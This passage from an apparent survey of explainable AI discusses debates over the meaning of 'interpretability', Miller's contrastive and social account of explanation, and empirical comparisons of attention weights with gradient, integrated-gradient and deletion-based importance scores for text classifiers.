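Bastings and Filippova cite Lipton in a discussion of what counts as an explanation, which stretches his text slightly. His main complaint is about "interpretability", and he treats explanations as one of several things people might mean by it. But the 2018 passages about correctness do criticise explanations, and many researchers use the two words interchangeably, as Beisbart and Räz point out.

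Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), distinguishes explaining an opaque model from building an interpretable one, and calls the term "explanation" misleading. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, in *What is Interpretability?* (2020), argue that neural networks are already explainable. For example, the output of a network that classifies breast scans follows logically from all its learned numbers, the numbers that encode the scan, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. Under a long-established philosophical account, a valid deduction from facts and general laws is an explanation, so this deduction explains the classification. It is still an explanation even though its complexity makes it hard to understand. Erasmus and colleagues therefore define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier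 to understand.

Under their definition, a good heatmap would interpret an explanation that already existed. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction rather arbitrary. They reply that interpretability researchers don't usually have an explanation that needs simplifying, because they want to understand the model and its behaviour. For a film review, the complete list of learned numbers would meet the philosophical standard but give a developer almost nothing to work with. The dispute supports Lipton's wider point that researchers have to say which kind of understanding is missing.

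### Objections from philosophers

The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further than Lipton in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She agrees that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and argues that this makes it impossible to judge whether a technical property is a correct formal definition of it. She also doubts that researchers need the concept, because people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve those goals.

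Krishnan separates the cause of an output from its justification. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. The description could be true and still give no reason to accept the answer. Similarly, a faithful heatmap could show that the word "asthma" lowered a patient's predicted risk without showing that it should have. But Krishnan says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

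Her advice to focus on goals has parallels in recent technical work. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes that researchers judge interpretability by the specific decisions and interventions it makes possible, though it keeps the word "interpretability".

Beisbart and Räz consider Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". They argue that understanding a model may be valuable in itself or, like money, useful for many purposes. The pneumonia model supports the second argument. A hospital can check a model for unfairness to a particular group without knowing how it works, but it can only run checks that somebody has thought of. Examining the model might reveal a problem that nobody had suspected, such as the lower risk it predicted for patients with asthma.

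In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) objects to Lipton directly. He accepts that interpretability takes several forms but denies that this makes it ill-defined. His argument considers only how well a person grasps the relation between a model's inputs and outputs. In a linear model, changing an input has the same effect everywhere, so someone who knows the effect at one point knows it at all points. A decision tree's behaviour in one region reveals nothing about its behaviour in others, but a small tree is easy to grasp because it divides the possible inputs in a simple way. The two models are therefore understandable for different but clear reasons. Räz compares this with mathematics, where different theorems need different methods of proof but mathematicians can still check whether a given proof is acceptable.

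He also answers the argument about linear models. He says that a large number of inputs makes every kind of model harder to understand, not just linear ones, and that interpretability should be a matter of degree. Changes in a weight such as the one for vaccination concern how the model relates to the world. In the invented example, a person who sees the weight of +0.03 knows exactly what the model computes and risks misunderstanding only the vaccine. This is a good reply if interpretability means understanding the model, but it doesn't help a researcher who wanted an interpretable model in order to learn about causes, which is one of the five motives Lipton found.

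Lipton's best answer to these critics is in his 2017 essay, written before any of them published. He argues that supporters and opponents of interpretability both make the mistake of not choosing a definition. A linear model is interpretable in that it is simple. It might provide verbal explanations through a post-hoc method, but it certainly does not explain which things in the world its predictions depend on. Nearly the opposite is true of a human decision-maker. He concludes that researchers "must move past the word interpretable" and decide which of its meanings matter.

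This largely answers Räz, who obtains clear results only after choosing one meaning, as Lipton recommends. Räz is still right that "ill-defined" was too strong a description of the concept, even if it was fair to many of the papers. The answer also brings Lipton close to Krishnan, since both want researchers to replace the general word with a specific aim. But Lipton still expects some of those aims to require transparency or post-hoc explanations, while Krishnan warns against assuming so.

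Lipton's remedy does not require one definition for the whole field. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) and *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) both propose general definitions, and both report Murphy's 2023 claim that no universal mathematical definition will ever exist. Even if Murphy is right, a researcher writing about attention can still state what the heatmap is supposed to show and test whether it does.

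## Miller's criticism: explanations built on researchers' intuition

A researcher can follow Lipton's advice to define explanation precisely and still choose a definition that helps nobody. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018; cited in later papers by its journal date, 2019), Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, argues that most work in explainable AI "uses only the researchers' intuition" of what makes an explanation good. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation for the article. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people produce, choose and judge explanations, and Miller wants AI researchers to start from their results.

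Part of Miller's worry is that the experts who understand a model best decide what counts as a good explanation, though they are badly placed to judge what would help someone who did not build it. He calls this "the inmates running the asylum", a phrase from Alan Cooper's book about programmers who design software for themselves.

Bastings and Filippova cite Miller and Lipton as critics of papers that do not define explanation, but this describes Lipton better than Miller. Miller notices that authors use related terms interchangeably, and he offers his own definitions, such as that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. But he mainly objects that researchers have not checked their intuitions against evidence about people, and a definition alone would not meet that objection. For example, researchers can test the narrow definition without learning whether it matches what people want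 to know.

### A scan of 23 papers

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) offer some evidence for the complaint in *Explainable AI*. They examined the reading list of a workshop on explainable AI as it stood on 16 May 2017. The organisers had invited people to suggest papers, but Miller and his co-authors had suggested none, so they could not have tilted the list towards their argument. Of the 23 papers listed, they excluded a survey of cognitive science research and five papers they judged off topic, which left 17.

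They then checked whether each paper cited research on how people explain things, counting only research based on experiments with people. They also checked whether the paper's own evaluation used data on human behaviour.

| Question about the 17 papers | Yes | No | Unclear or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cite experimental research on human explanation? | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Does its evaluation use data on human behaviour? | 4 | 10 | 3 |

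Only one of the five papers that cited such research also built on it, and that paper was itself a survey. According to the individual scores in the appendix, none of the 17 papers both cited this research and tested explanations on people. Four ran such tests without citing the research. Of the five that cited it, three reported no human data, and the other two had no algorithm to test.

Miller and colleagues call the scan "merely illustrative", and it is too small to measure a whole field. It also counts citations, which are a poor guide to quality. A 2016 method by Ribeiro and colleagues for explaining the predictions of any classifier scored zero for citations, but Miller and colleagues praise it because its developers ran their own experiments to learn how people judge explanations. The scan supports the claim that explainable-AI researchers seldom consulted this literature in 2017.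 Miller and colleagues did not examine whether those researchers' explanations were worse as a result.

### Four findings about how people explain

Miller picks out four findings that he believes most AI researchers do not know.

**Explanations are contrastive.** People ask why P happened rather than Q, even if they mention only P. Miller calls Q the *foil*. In one of his examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. In an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon that Miller cites, participants who described robots mentioned significantly more features than those who explained why the robots belonged to a particular category. Those explaining concentrated on the features that distinguish one category from another.

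**Explanations are selected.** An event has far more causes than people want in an explanation. Kahneman and Tversky gave participants a short story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager under the influence of drugs drives a truck into his car. Hilton, a psychologist, later drew the story's causal chain and needed more than 20 events and 30 causes. Participants completed a sentence beginning "if only". When Mr Jones took an unusual route home, they tended to imagine undoing the choice of route, and when he left work early, they more often undid the early departure. Participants asked to imagine themselves as relatives of the teenager more often undid the teenager's actions. What people selected depended on what was unusual and whose perspective they took.

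Miller argues that probabilities matter less than causes in explanations. He imagines a student who asks why she scored only 50 per cent in an exam. Hearing that most students scored about 50 per cent will not satisfy her, because it gives no cause. People do not always prefer the most probable cause either. Lombrozo described a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several diseases at once. Without information about how common the diseases were, participants chose the single disease. Many still did so when the figures made the combination more likely, and they preferred the combination only when it was much more likely. But the bias shrank when Lombrozo stated the probability of the combination directly. Some participants may have cared about probability but failed to work it out, which weakens the experiment's support for Miller's claim that "Probabilities probably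 don't matter".

Explanations are social. The person explaining takes account of what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. Each participant then had to explain the assault to a partner who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants tended to choose a cause they thought the partner had not heard, so their explanations of the same assault differed.

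### Causal attribution and causal explanation

The George experiment also illustrates a distinction that is central to much of Miller's criticism. *Causal attribution* means working out which causes produced an event. *Causal explanation* also requires selecting the causes that bear on the question and conveying them to the person who asked. All the participants had the same report, but they differed in what they selected and said. Miller argues that extracting a chain of causes from a program and displaying it is only attribution, although someone might use the display to construct an explanation. By this standard, most research on explainable AI leaves out steps that an explanation requires.

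Miller adds that attribution is often the easiest part, because the model's causes are well understood and accessible. This is reasonable for a program that follows explicit rules but much less true of neural networks, as the dispute over attention weights illustrates. If a developer's list of causes is mistaken, the explanation will be false even if they select from the list carefully and present the causes well.

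Miller's findings cannot be used to detect that mistake, since they describe which explanations people give and accept. In the attention dispute's terms, they are evidence about plausibility. Miller treats truth as necessary for a good explanation, but he also suggests that a less likely, more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to make a person trust the system and act in some positive way. This is close to what Lipton feared from methods designed to please people.

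### Why a fly rather than a beetle?

Miller's running example is an imaginary system that sorts images of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, by their physical features.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

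Suppose the system labels an image "fly" and someone asks why it did not choose "beetle". Miller's answer is that the animal has five eyes and a beetle has two. Its six legs are irrelevant, because a beetle also has six. If the person asks instead why the label is not "bee", the number of eyes is also irrelevant, because bees and flies both have five in Miller's table. The answer is now that the animal has two wings instead of four, and no stinger. The explanation changes with the foil, the alternative the person asks about, even though the image and the label stay the same.

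The rule behind these answers comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, who criticised the word "interpretability"). To explain why P happened rather than Q, a person must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Peter Lipton argues that this is usually easier than giving a full explanation, because the person can leave out anything the two cases share. He adds that it is no easier when the foil, Q, is simply "not P", since explaining why something is a fly rather than not a fly requires citing all the causes.

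A ranking of features by importance does not include the foil. Suppose a classifier scores each label by adding one contribution per feature, then chooses the label with the highest score. The contributions below are invented and omit compound eyes, which all three insects have.

| Feature of the image | Fly | Beetle | Bee | Fly minus beetle | Fly minus bee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six legs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
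| Five eyes | 2 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Two wings | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| No stinger | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The six legs rank first by contribution to "fly". This ranking is correct for the classifier, but it is not an answer to either question, and it stays the same whichever foil the person has in mind. Subtracting the contributions to the foil removes the legs. It leaves the eyes for one foil, and the wings and the missing stinger for the other.

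### How a token heatmap compares

A token heatmap is selective in that it reduces a fifty-word review to a few brightly coloured words, roughly as people reduce the thirty causes of Mr Jones's death to a few. But a heatmap ranks tokens by the size of a number, while people look for what is unusual or what the listener does not know.

Brevity also has a drawback, according to another experiment in Miller's review. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). People liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often. A heatmap that correctly highlights only "waste" would be sound but incomplete.

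The heatmap falls furthest short of Miller's account in his view of explanation as a social exchange. It cannot clarify anything for a reader who asks, and everyone sees the same picture, so a developer who already knows that the classifier treats "waste" as negative learns nothing from seeing the word highlighted. Miller's finding about probabilities hardly applies, since an importance score is not a statistic about other cases. Whether the score identifies a cause depends on how the researcher computed it.

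A heatmap usually doesn't specify a foil either, but for a film review this may not matter. The review classifier in the 2019 dispute has only two labels, so anything that counts towards "negative" also counts against "positive". Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) confirmed this for a more recent model in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*. They computed heatmaps for film-review sentences with and without an explicit foil, and the highlighted words agreed almost perfectly (0.99, where 1 is complete agreement). Miller's objection therefore has little force against the sentiment classifiers in the attention studies. It becomes serious for models with many possible outputs, such as a language model, which chooses each token from tens of thousands.

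### Importance scores for a difference

Researchers have since built the foil into the score itself, with methods for images appearing by 2018. For text classifiers, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, used the fact that the last step of many classifiers is linear. The model turns a text into a vector h, and the score of each label is the dot product of h with that label's own vector w. The model prefers the fact (the label it chose) to the foil exactly when

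(w_fact − w_foil) · h > 0

Only the part of h that lies along the direction w_fact − w_foil affects this choice, so they discard the rest. They measure a phrase's importance by masking it and seeing how far the probability of the fact falls, with the probability calculated over only the fact and the foil. Their example is a biography of a dentist who works at a medical centre and specialises in oral surgery. The medical centre helps explain why the label is "dentist" rather than "accountant", but it does little to rule out "surgeon".

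Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended the approach to the next token that a language model predicts. They adapted three existing saliency methods, of which deletion is the easiest to follow. If q is the model's output for a token, x is the input, and x₋ᵢ is the input with token i blanked out, the contrastive score is

S(i) = [q(target | x) − q(target | x₋ᵢ)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x₋ᵢ)]

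The first bracket is the ordinary importance score for the token the model chose, and the second is the same score for the foil. An input token that contributes equally to both gets zero, like the fly's six legs.

In their main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary scores usually give the most weight to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". The important word is "dog" when explaining why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when explaining why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking".

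Yin and Neubig also tested the scores on pairs of sentences in which grammar permits only one of two words, such as "herself" and "himself" after "Katherine can't help". Contrastive scores generally ranked the deciding word ("Katherine") higher than ordinary scores did, and the ordinary scores did not always do better than random numbers. These results are encouraging, but the test assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would point to.

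They then asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two tokens GPT-2 had preferred.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient, ordinary | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient, contrastive | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Deletion, ordinary | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Deletion, contrastive | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Adding a foil raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with either method. With the deletion method, the share of explanations that students called useful rose by 18 points, so their opinion of the explanations improved much more than their ability to predict the model. The task also suited contrastive explanations, since every question was a choice between two tokens.

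Yin and Neubig's results leave open whether people explain contrastively without being prompted. Eberle and colleagues tested this with 100 short biographies of medical workers. They asked some annotators to highlight the words showing why a person was, for example, a nurse, and asked others why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. Annotators given a foil highlighted about four words on average, compared with eight for the others. But the two groups agreed with each other about as well as annotators within one group did, and heatmaps computed with and without a foil matched the human highlights almost equally well. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively.

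Miller could reply that the annotators who were given no explicit foil supplied their own. That may be true, but it makes his claim very hard to refute, because almost any answer fits some unstated foil. His own review mentions philosophers who reject the general claim. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that people ask some why-questions out of plain curiosity and want the whole causal story. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that an explicit foil makes an explanation shorter and more specific.

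Someone still has to find the foil, which Miller expected to be difficult because people often leave it unsaid. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the mistakes of small open language models on four benchmarks. For each failure, the researchers looked for the first wrong token, which the model had to have clearly preferred, and a better token that would have put the model back on course. They found suitable pairs for 41 per cent of failures in mathematics but only 17 to 21 per cent in coding, following instructions and multi-step tasks for AI agents. Looser criteria would have admitted more cases. Even among these pairs, the scores were informative for only some failures.

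An importance score depends on more than the foil. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that a score for a language model has no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies the question, including the output to explain, the exact quantity to measure and the tokens that can receive credit. In one test on 120 questions, Nguyen scored the prompt's tokens for their importance to the same predicted tokens, first using the model's raw output (the logit) and then using the log-probability, which also depends on the outputs for all other tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.57. The log-probability in effect compares the predicted token with an average of the whole vocabulary, so a researcher who uses it has picked a very broad foil, perhaps without noticing.

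### Everyday explanation and the developer

Defenders of the attention studies can also reply that Miller was writing about different users. He limits his article to "everyday" explanation and is often concerned with lay people, who he thinks cannot be expected to interpret a chain of causes. Bastings and Filippova point out that the attention studies mostly served developers. Cooper complained that programmers design for themselves when they should be designing for someone else. If the user is another developer, a researcher's intuition about what is helpful at least comes from the kind of person who will use the explanation.

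This reply only partly succeeds. By "everyday", Miller means an explanation of why one particular thing happened, rather than a general scientific law, and a heatmap for a single prediction fits that description. His examples also aren't all about lay people, since the users of his arthropod system are entomologists. Developers may not need a simple story or a tactful conversation, but they often start with an output that surprised them. Tan and colleagues ask why a model produced the wrong token instead of the right one, which is a contrastive question. A heatmap for the wrong token alone can mostly highlight words that would have supported either token.

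## What "important" means, and whether attention weights measure it

A film review with two possible labels has an obvious foil, so the most serious part of Miller's criticism doesn't apply to its heatmap. Ranking the words by importance still requires choosing how to measure it. Attention weights are one candidate, and Sun lists four other families of methods: deleting or replacing tokens, computing gradients, fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one text, and averaging a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens (Shapley methods). These measures can rank the same words differently, so a verdict on attention depends partly on which measures it is compared with.

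### Formulas for importance

Bastings and Filippova set out four measures that developers could use instead of attention. Let f(x) be the model's score for a label, and let xᵢ be the vector for the word at position i. The gradient ∇ᵢf(x) is a list of slopes, one for each number in xᵢ.

| Measure | Score for word i | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖ | How strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in the word's vector |
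| Gradient × input | ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ | What the word adds, if the slope stays the same all the way down to zero |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢf(b + (k/m)(x − b)) | What the word adds, using the average slope between an "empty" text and the real one |
| Leave-one-out deletion | f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ) | How far the output falls when the word is gone |

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. In integrated gradients, b is a baseline that represents missing input, such as a vector of zeros for every word. The counter k runs from 1 to m, so the software computes gradients for m blends of the baseline and the real text. In leave-one-out deletion, x₋ᵢ is the text without word i. Some researchers remove the word, and others keep its position but set its vector to zero.

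The methods differ in how much computation they need. A gradient takes one forward and one backward run of the model, and integrated gradients repeats this m times. Leave-one-out deletion takes one forward run for the full text and another for each word, or 51 runs for a 50-word review.

Bastings and Filippova distinguish a model's *sensitivity* to a word from the word's contribution to the prediction, which they call *saliency*. The gradient norm measures sensitivity, while gradient × input and integrated gradients measure contribution. Suppose a model's score is 5p + q, with inputs p = 0.1 and q = 2. The model is five times as sensitive to p as to q, but p contributes only 0.5 to the score, while q contributes 2. The more important input is therefore p if a developer wants to know which one would change the score most if edited slightly, and q if the developer wants to know which one contributed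 most to the score.

In this linear model, gradient × input, integrated gradients from zero, and deletion all give the same contributions, 0.5 and 2. They can disagree only when the slope changes between the real input and the empty one, as it does in a neural network.

### When either word is enough

A model could score how negative a review is with the formula min(1, a + b), where a is 1 if the review contains "awful" and 0 otherwise, and b is defined the same way for "waste". The word "film" has no effect. A review with all three words scores 1, the maximum.

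| Measure | "awful" | "waste" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out deletion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score when only this word remains | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Deleting either "awful" or "waste" leaves a + b = 1, so the score stays at 1. The gradients are 0 because a + b is 2, well above the point where the score stops rising. Researchers call this *saturation*. Both measures therefore rate "awful" and "waste", the only two words the model uses, as no more important than "film".

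Integrated gradients was designed to handle saturation. It raises both words together from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 until the halfway point, where a + b reaches 1, and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5 and each word moves by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full change in the output. But these scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline text already contains "awful", the output is already 1, the slope is 0 along the whole path, and both words get 0.

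These numbers are all correct. Deleting "awful" leaves the model's score unchanged, and the last row shows that "awful" is sufficient by itself. Someone who asks for the most important word has to say which of these facts they want, and in this review no measure identifies a single most important word.

### Attention compared with gradients and deletion

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should correlate with other measures of importance. They tested this on twelve data sets. In seven, the model assigned a text one of two labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, hockey or baseball for a newsgroup post, and acute or chronic for a patient's anaemia. In four, it answered questions about a passage. In the last, it decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither.

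Their main model was the bidirectional LSTM classifier with a single attention step. For contrast, they trained an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately before attention combines the results. Each of its states contains information from only one word, so each attention weight applies to a single word.

For each text, they used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradients and by leave-one-out deletion. Without ties, a τ of 0.37 means that two rankings put 68.5 per cent of word pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.65 means 82.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random rankings.

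| Data set | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and deletion | Averaging encoder: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anaemia (acute or chronic) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| bAbI, questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

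The ranges cover the averages for different labels. For the review containing "what a waste of time", the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.29. Agreement was somewhat higher where a few words almost determine the label, as in tweets about drug side effects.

Jain and Wallace's gradient measure is closer to contribution than to sensitivity. They represent each word as a list with a 1 in that word's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and take the slope of the model's output with respect to the 1. By the chain rule, this slope equals ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ, so their measure is the absolute value of gradient × input.

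They also hold the attention weights fixed while computing the gradient, which affects the comparison between the two models. The classifier's total is Σⱼ αⱼrⱼ, where αⱼ is the attention weight on state j and rⱼ is that state's own number. In the averaging encoder, word i affects only rᵢ, so its gradient score is αᵢ times the word's effect on rᵢ. The attention weight is therefore a factor in the score they compare it with, so some agreement is built in. In the LSTM, word i can affect every rⱼ, so its score combines all the attention weights.

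Deletion avoids this complication because the model recomputes its attention for the shortened text. The correlations were again higher for the averaging encoder than for the LSTM, by about 0.375 on average. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the problem arises because the LSTM mixes information.

Gradients and deletion correlated more closely with each other than attention did with either, by more than 0.2 on average, except on the sentence pairs. Jain and Wallace use this result to answer the objection that a long text contains many irrelevant words, whose ranking is mostly noise and would lower any correlation. They argue that the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and deletion.

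They warn that gradients and deletion are not "ground truth", and that how strong a correlation should be is subjective. In the "awful" and "waste" example, for instance, if attention gave those two words weights of 0.5 each and "film" a weight of 0, its ranking would be sensible, but neither gradients nor deletion would confirm it. The experiment therefore shows that attention in these LSTMs measures something different from the usual scores, but doesn't by itself establish that attention is the one in error.

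### Removing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith changed the attention weights directly and observed the output, rather than comparing whole rankings of words. They set one weight to zero and renormalised the others, dividing them by their sum so that they again added up to 1. Without renormalising, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way the model never encountered in training.

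In the invented review "what a waste", removing the weight of 0.844 from "waste" raises the weights on the other two words to 0.73 and 0.27. If the LSTM's states for those two words contain no sentiment, the output moves from 0.01 to 0.5. If the LSTM has spread the negative signal evenly, so that the three states score −4.5, −4.5 and −4.6, the output stays at about 0.01.

Serrano and Smith tested classifiers that sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings in three collections of reviews. Many of the models attended to sentences rather than words in their final step. For each text, Serrano and Smith removed the word or sentence with the most attention and, separately, another chosen at random. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, removing the top sentence left the decision unchanged in roughly 86 to 91 per cent of texts, depending on the data set.

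The item with the highest attention weight still mattered more than a random one. In about 8 to 12 per cent of texts, removing the top item changed the decision and removing the random item did not. The reverse happened in only 1 to 3 per cent. But even when the top item's weight exceeded the random item's by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect on the output.

The top sentence may be important even if removing it leaves the decision unchanged, because another sentence may be enough by itself. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. If another ranking repeatedly needs fewer removals than the attention ranking, attention does not rank the decisive items highest.

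They compared attention with a random order and two orders based on gradients, which here are slopes with respect to the attention weights, not the words. The first gradient order ranks the states by slope, which measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. In the simple film-review classifier, the slope for a weight αᵢ is proportional to rᵢ, the state's own number. The second ranks the states by the slope multiplied by the weight, which in this classifier is proportional to αᵢrᵢ, the state's contribution to the total.

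Removal in order of attention weight often changed the decision sooner than removal in random order. But in 10 of the 16 models that mix context into the states, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for over half of the texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient order was faster outnumbered those on which the attention order was faster by at least 1.6 to 1. In models that do not mix context, attention generally did as well as gradients or better. Ordering by weight times gradient was often slightly better than ordering by gradient alone.

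These results are less damaging to attention if the narrow definition requires only the single most important item. Of 24 models, including those that do not mix context, 14 changed their decision more often when the top item by attention was removed than when the top item by gradient was removed. The advantage of gradients in those 14 models came from items further down the ranking. Ranking by the product of weight and gradient gave a better top item than attention did in every model.

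Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their test ties importance to the winning label. The test would assign little importance to a sentence that strongly supported a losing label, although someone might reasonably call that sentence influential.

Attention does better under another measure, mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) used it in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, on nearly the same data sets as Jain and Wallace. They ranked the hidden states within each text by attention, pooled states of the same rank across the test set, and estimated the mutual information between each pool and the model's outputs.

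For the bidirectional LSTM with additive attention, the combination that Jain and Wallace had studied, ranks with more attention consistently tended to have more mutual information. This relationship did not hold when the attention weights were close together. Wen and colleagues conclude that attention can serve as a shortcut to an explanation if developers combine it with suitable components.

Their result is compatible with the earlier failures because pooling shows what highly attended states are like across a whole test set, whereas a heatmap is used to make a claim about one review. A state can also contain information about the output without being necessary for it, since an LSTM may copy the same information into many states.

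### The case for saliency methods and their disagreements

Bastings and Filippova recommend saliency methods to developers and also argue that convenience doesn't justify using attention instead. Computing a gradient takes one line of code in a standard software library, and the extra backward pass requires little computation. They cite a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods matched words with their translations better than attention did.

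These are good reasons not to use attention by default, but they do not show that saliency methods work. Bastings and Filippova do not endorse a particular method, and they note that some give unreliable or unintuitive results. In the "awful" and "waste" example, three of the four formulas give the decisive words the same score as "film". A developer who takes their advice must still choose a formula, and that choice can matter as much as the decision to stop using attention.

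In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared four methods of ranking tokens on BERT by keeping only each method's highest-ranked tokens and measuring how much of the original prediction survived. A score of 1 means the full prediction survived, and 0 means the model did no better than with an empty text. One of the methods, LIME, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text.

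| Method | Short film-review sentences | Full IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.617 | 0.182 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.492 | 0.149 |
| Attention | 0.398 | 0.385 |
| Gradient | 0.394 | 0.519 |

The gradient came last on the short sentences and first on the full reviews. Integrated gradients, which in theory handles saturation better, came last on the full reviews. A developer who picked a method using one data set could easily have picked the wrong method for the other.

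Saliency methods also disagree when researchers use them to score a network's internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP, a Shapley method, with integrated gradients and another gradient-based score on 116 internal features of a sentiment model. The rank correlations between the three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. The two gradient-based methods agreed closely with each other but only moderately with SHAP. Internal features are not tokens, so these figures do not measure how much word heatmaps would differ.

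Some instability may be unavoidable. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are correlated. The "awful" and "waste" example suggests why. The two words are interchangeable in the formula, so a complete ranking has to break the tie arbitrarily, and a slightly different model could break it the other way. The theorem does not formally cover attention weights, but in a small test on ten sentences, fine-tuned variants of a language model reversed the order of 14.5 per cent of neighbouring tokens when the tokens were ranked by attention.

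### Deletion creates unnatural texts

Deleting a word shows what the model does without it, but this may not settle these disagreements, because the shortened text may look like nothing the model saw in training. Bastings and Filippova point out that the predicted probability may then fall because the input is strange rather than because an important word is missing. This problem affects leave-one-out scores as well as the tests researchers use to judge other methods.

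Basu and Chakraborty illustrate it with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives the positive label a score of 0.78 for the full phrase and 0.50 for an empty text. Suppose an explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". If the researcher deletes everything else, the score is 0.72, so the explanation preserves

(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

of the prediction. If the researcher instead fills the gaps with words from other texts, giving "gorgeous a seductive an", the score is 0.61 and the result is only 0.39.

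They also compare each explanation with 50 random selections of the same number of tokens and report how often the explanation does better. In this example, it does better 92 per cent of the time with deletion and 68 per cent with replacement words. This comparison helps because removing almost any large part of a text can damage the output.

How words are removed can reverse a comparison between methods. In one test, a Llama 3.2 model judged how pairs of sentences were related. When words were deleted, attention beat random selections in 86.4 per cent of comparisons and the gradient did so in 83.7 per cent. When words were replaced instead, attention's win rate was only 42.6 per cent, worse than chance, while the gradient's was 83.4 per cent. This was the most extreme case. In five of 28 combinations of models and tasks, changing how words were removed moved attention across the 55 per cent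 win rate that Basu and Chakraborty use as their threshold for positive evidence.

Replacement words can also cause problems by bringing in clues about the label from other texts. Basu and Chakraborty therefore recommend removing words in at least two ways, and they treat disagreement between the results as real uncertainty about the explanation.

Another approach blanks out words at random, with probabilities based on their importance scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in an existing test of this kind, in which methods with higher average scores keep more of the text. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores then scored better on preserving the prediction, 0.132 against 0.089. Huang and Chan's revised test rescales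 the scores so every method keeps the same expected share of the text, though they acknowledge that the blanked inputs may still be unnatural.

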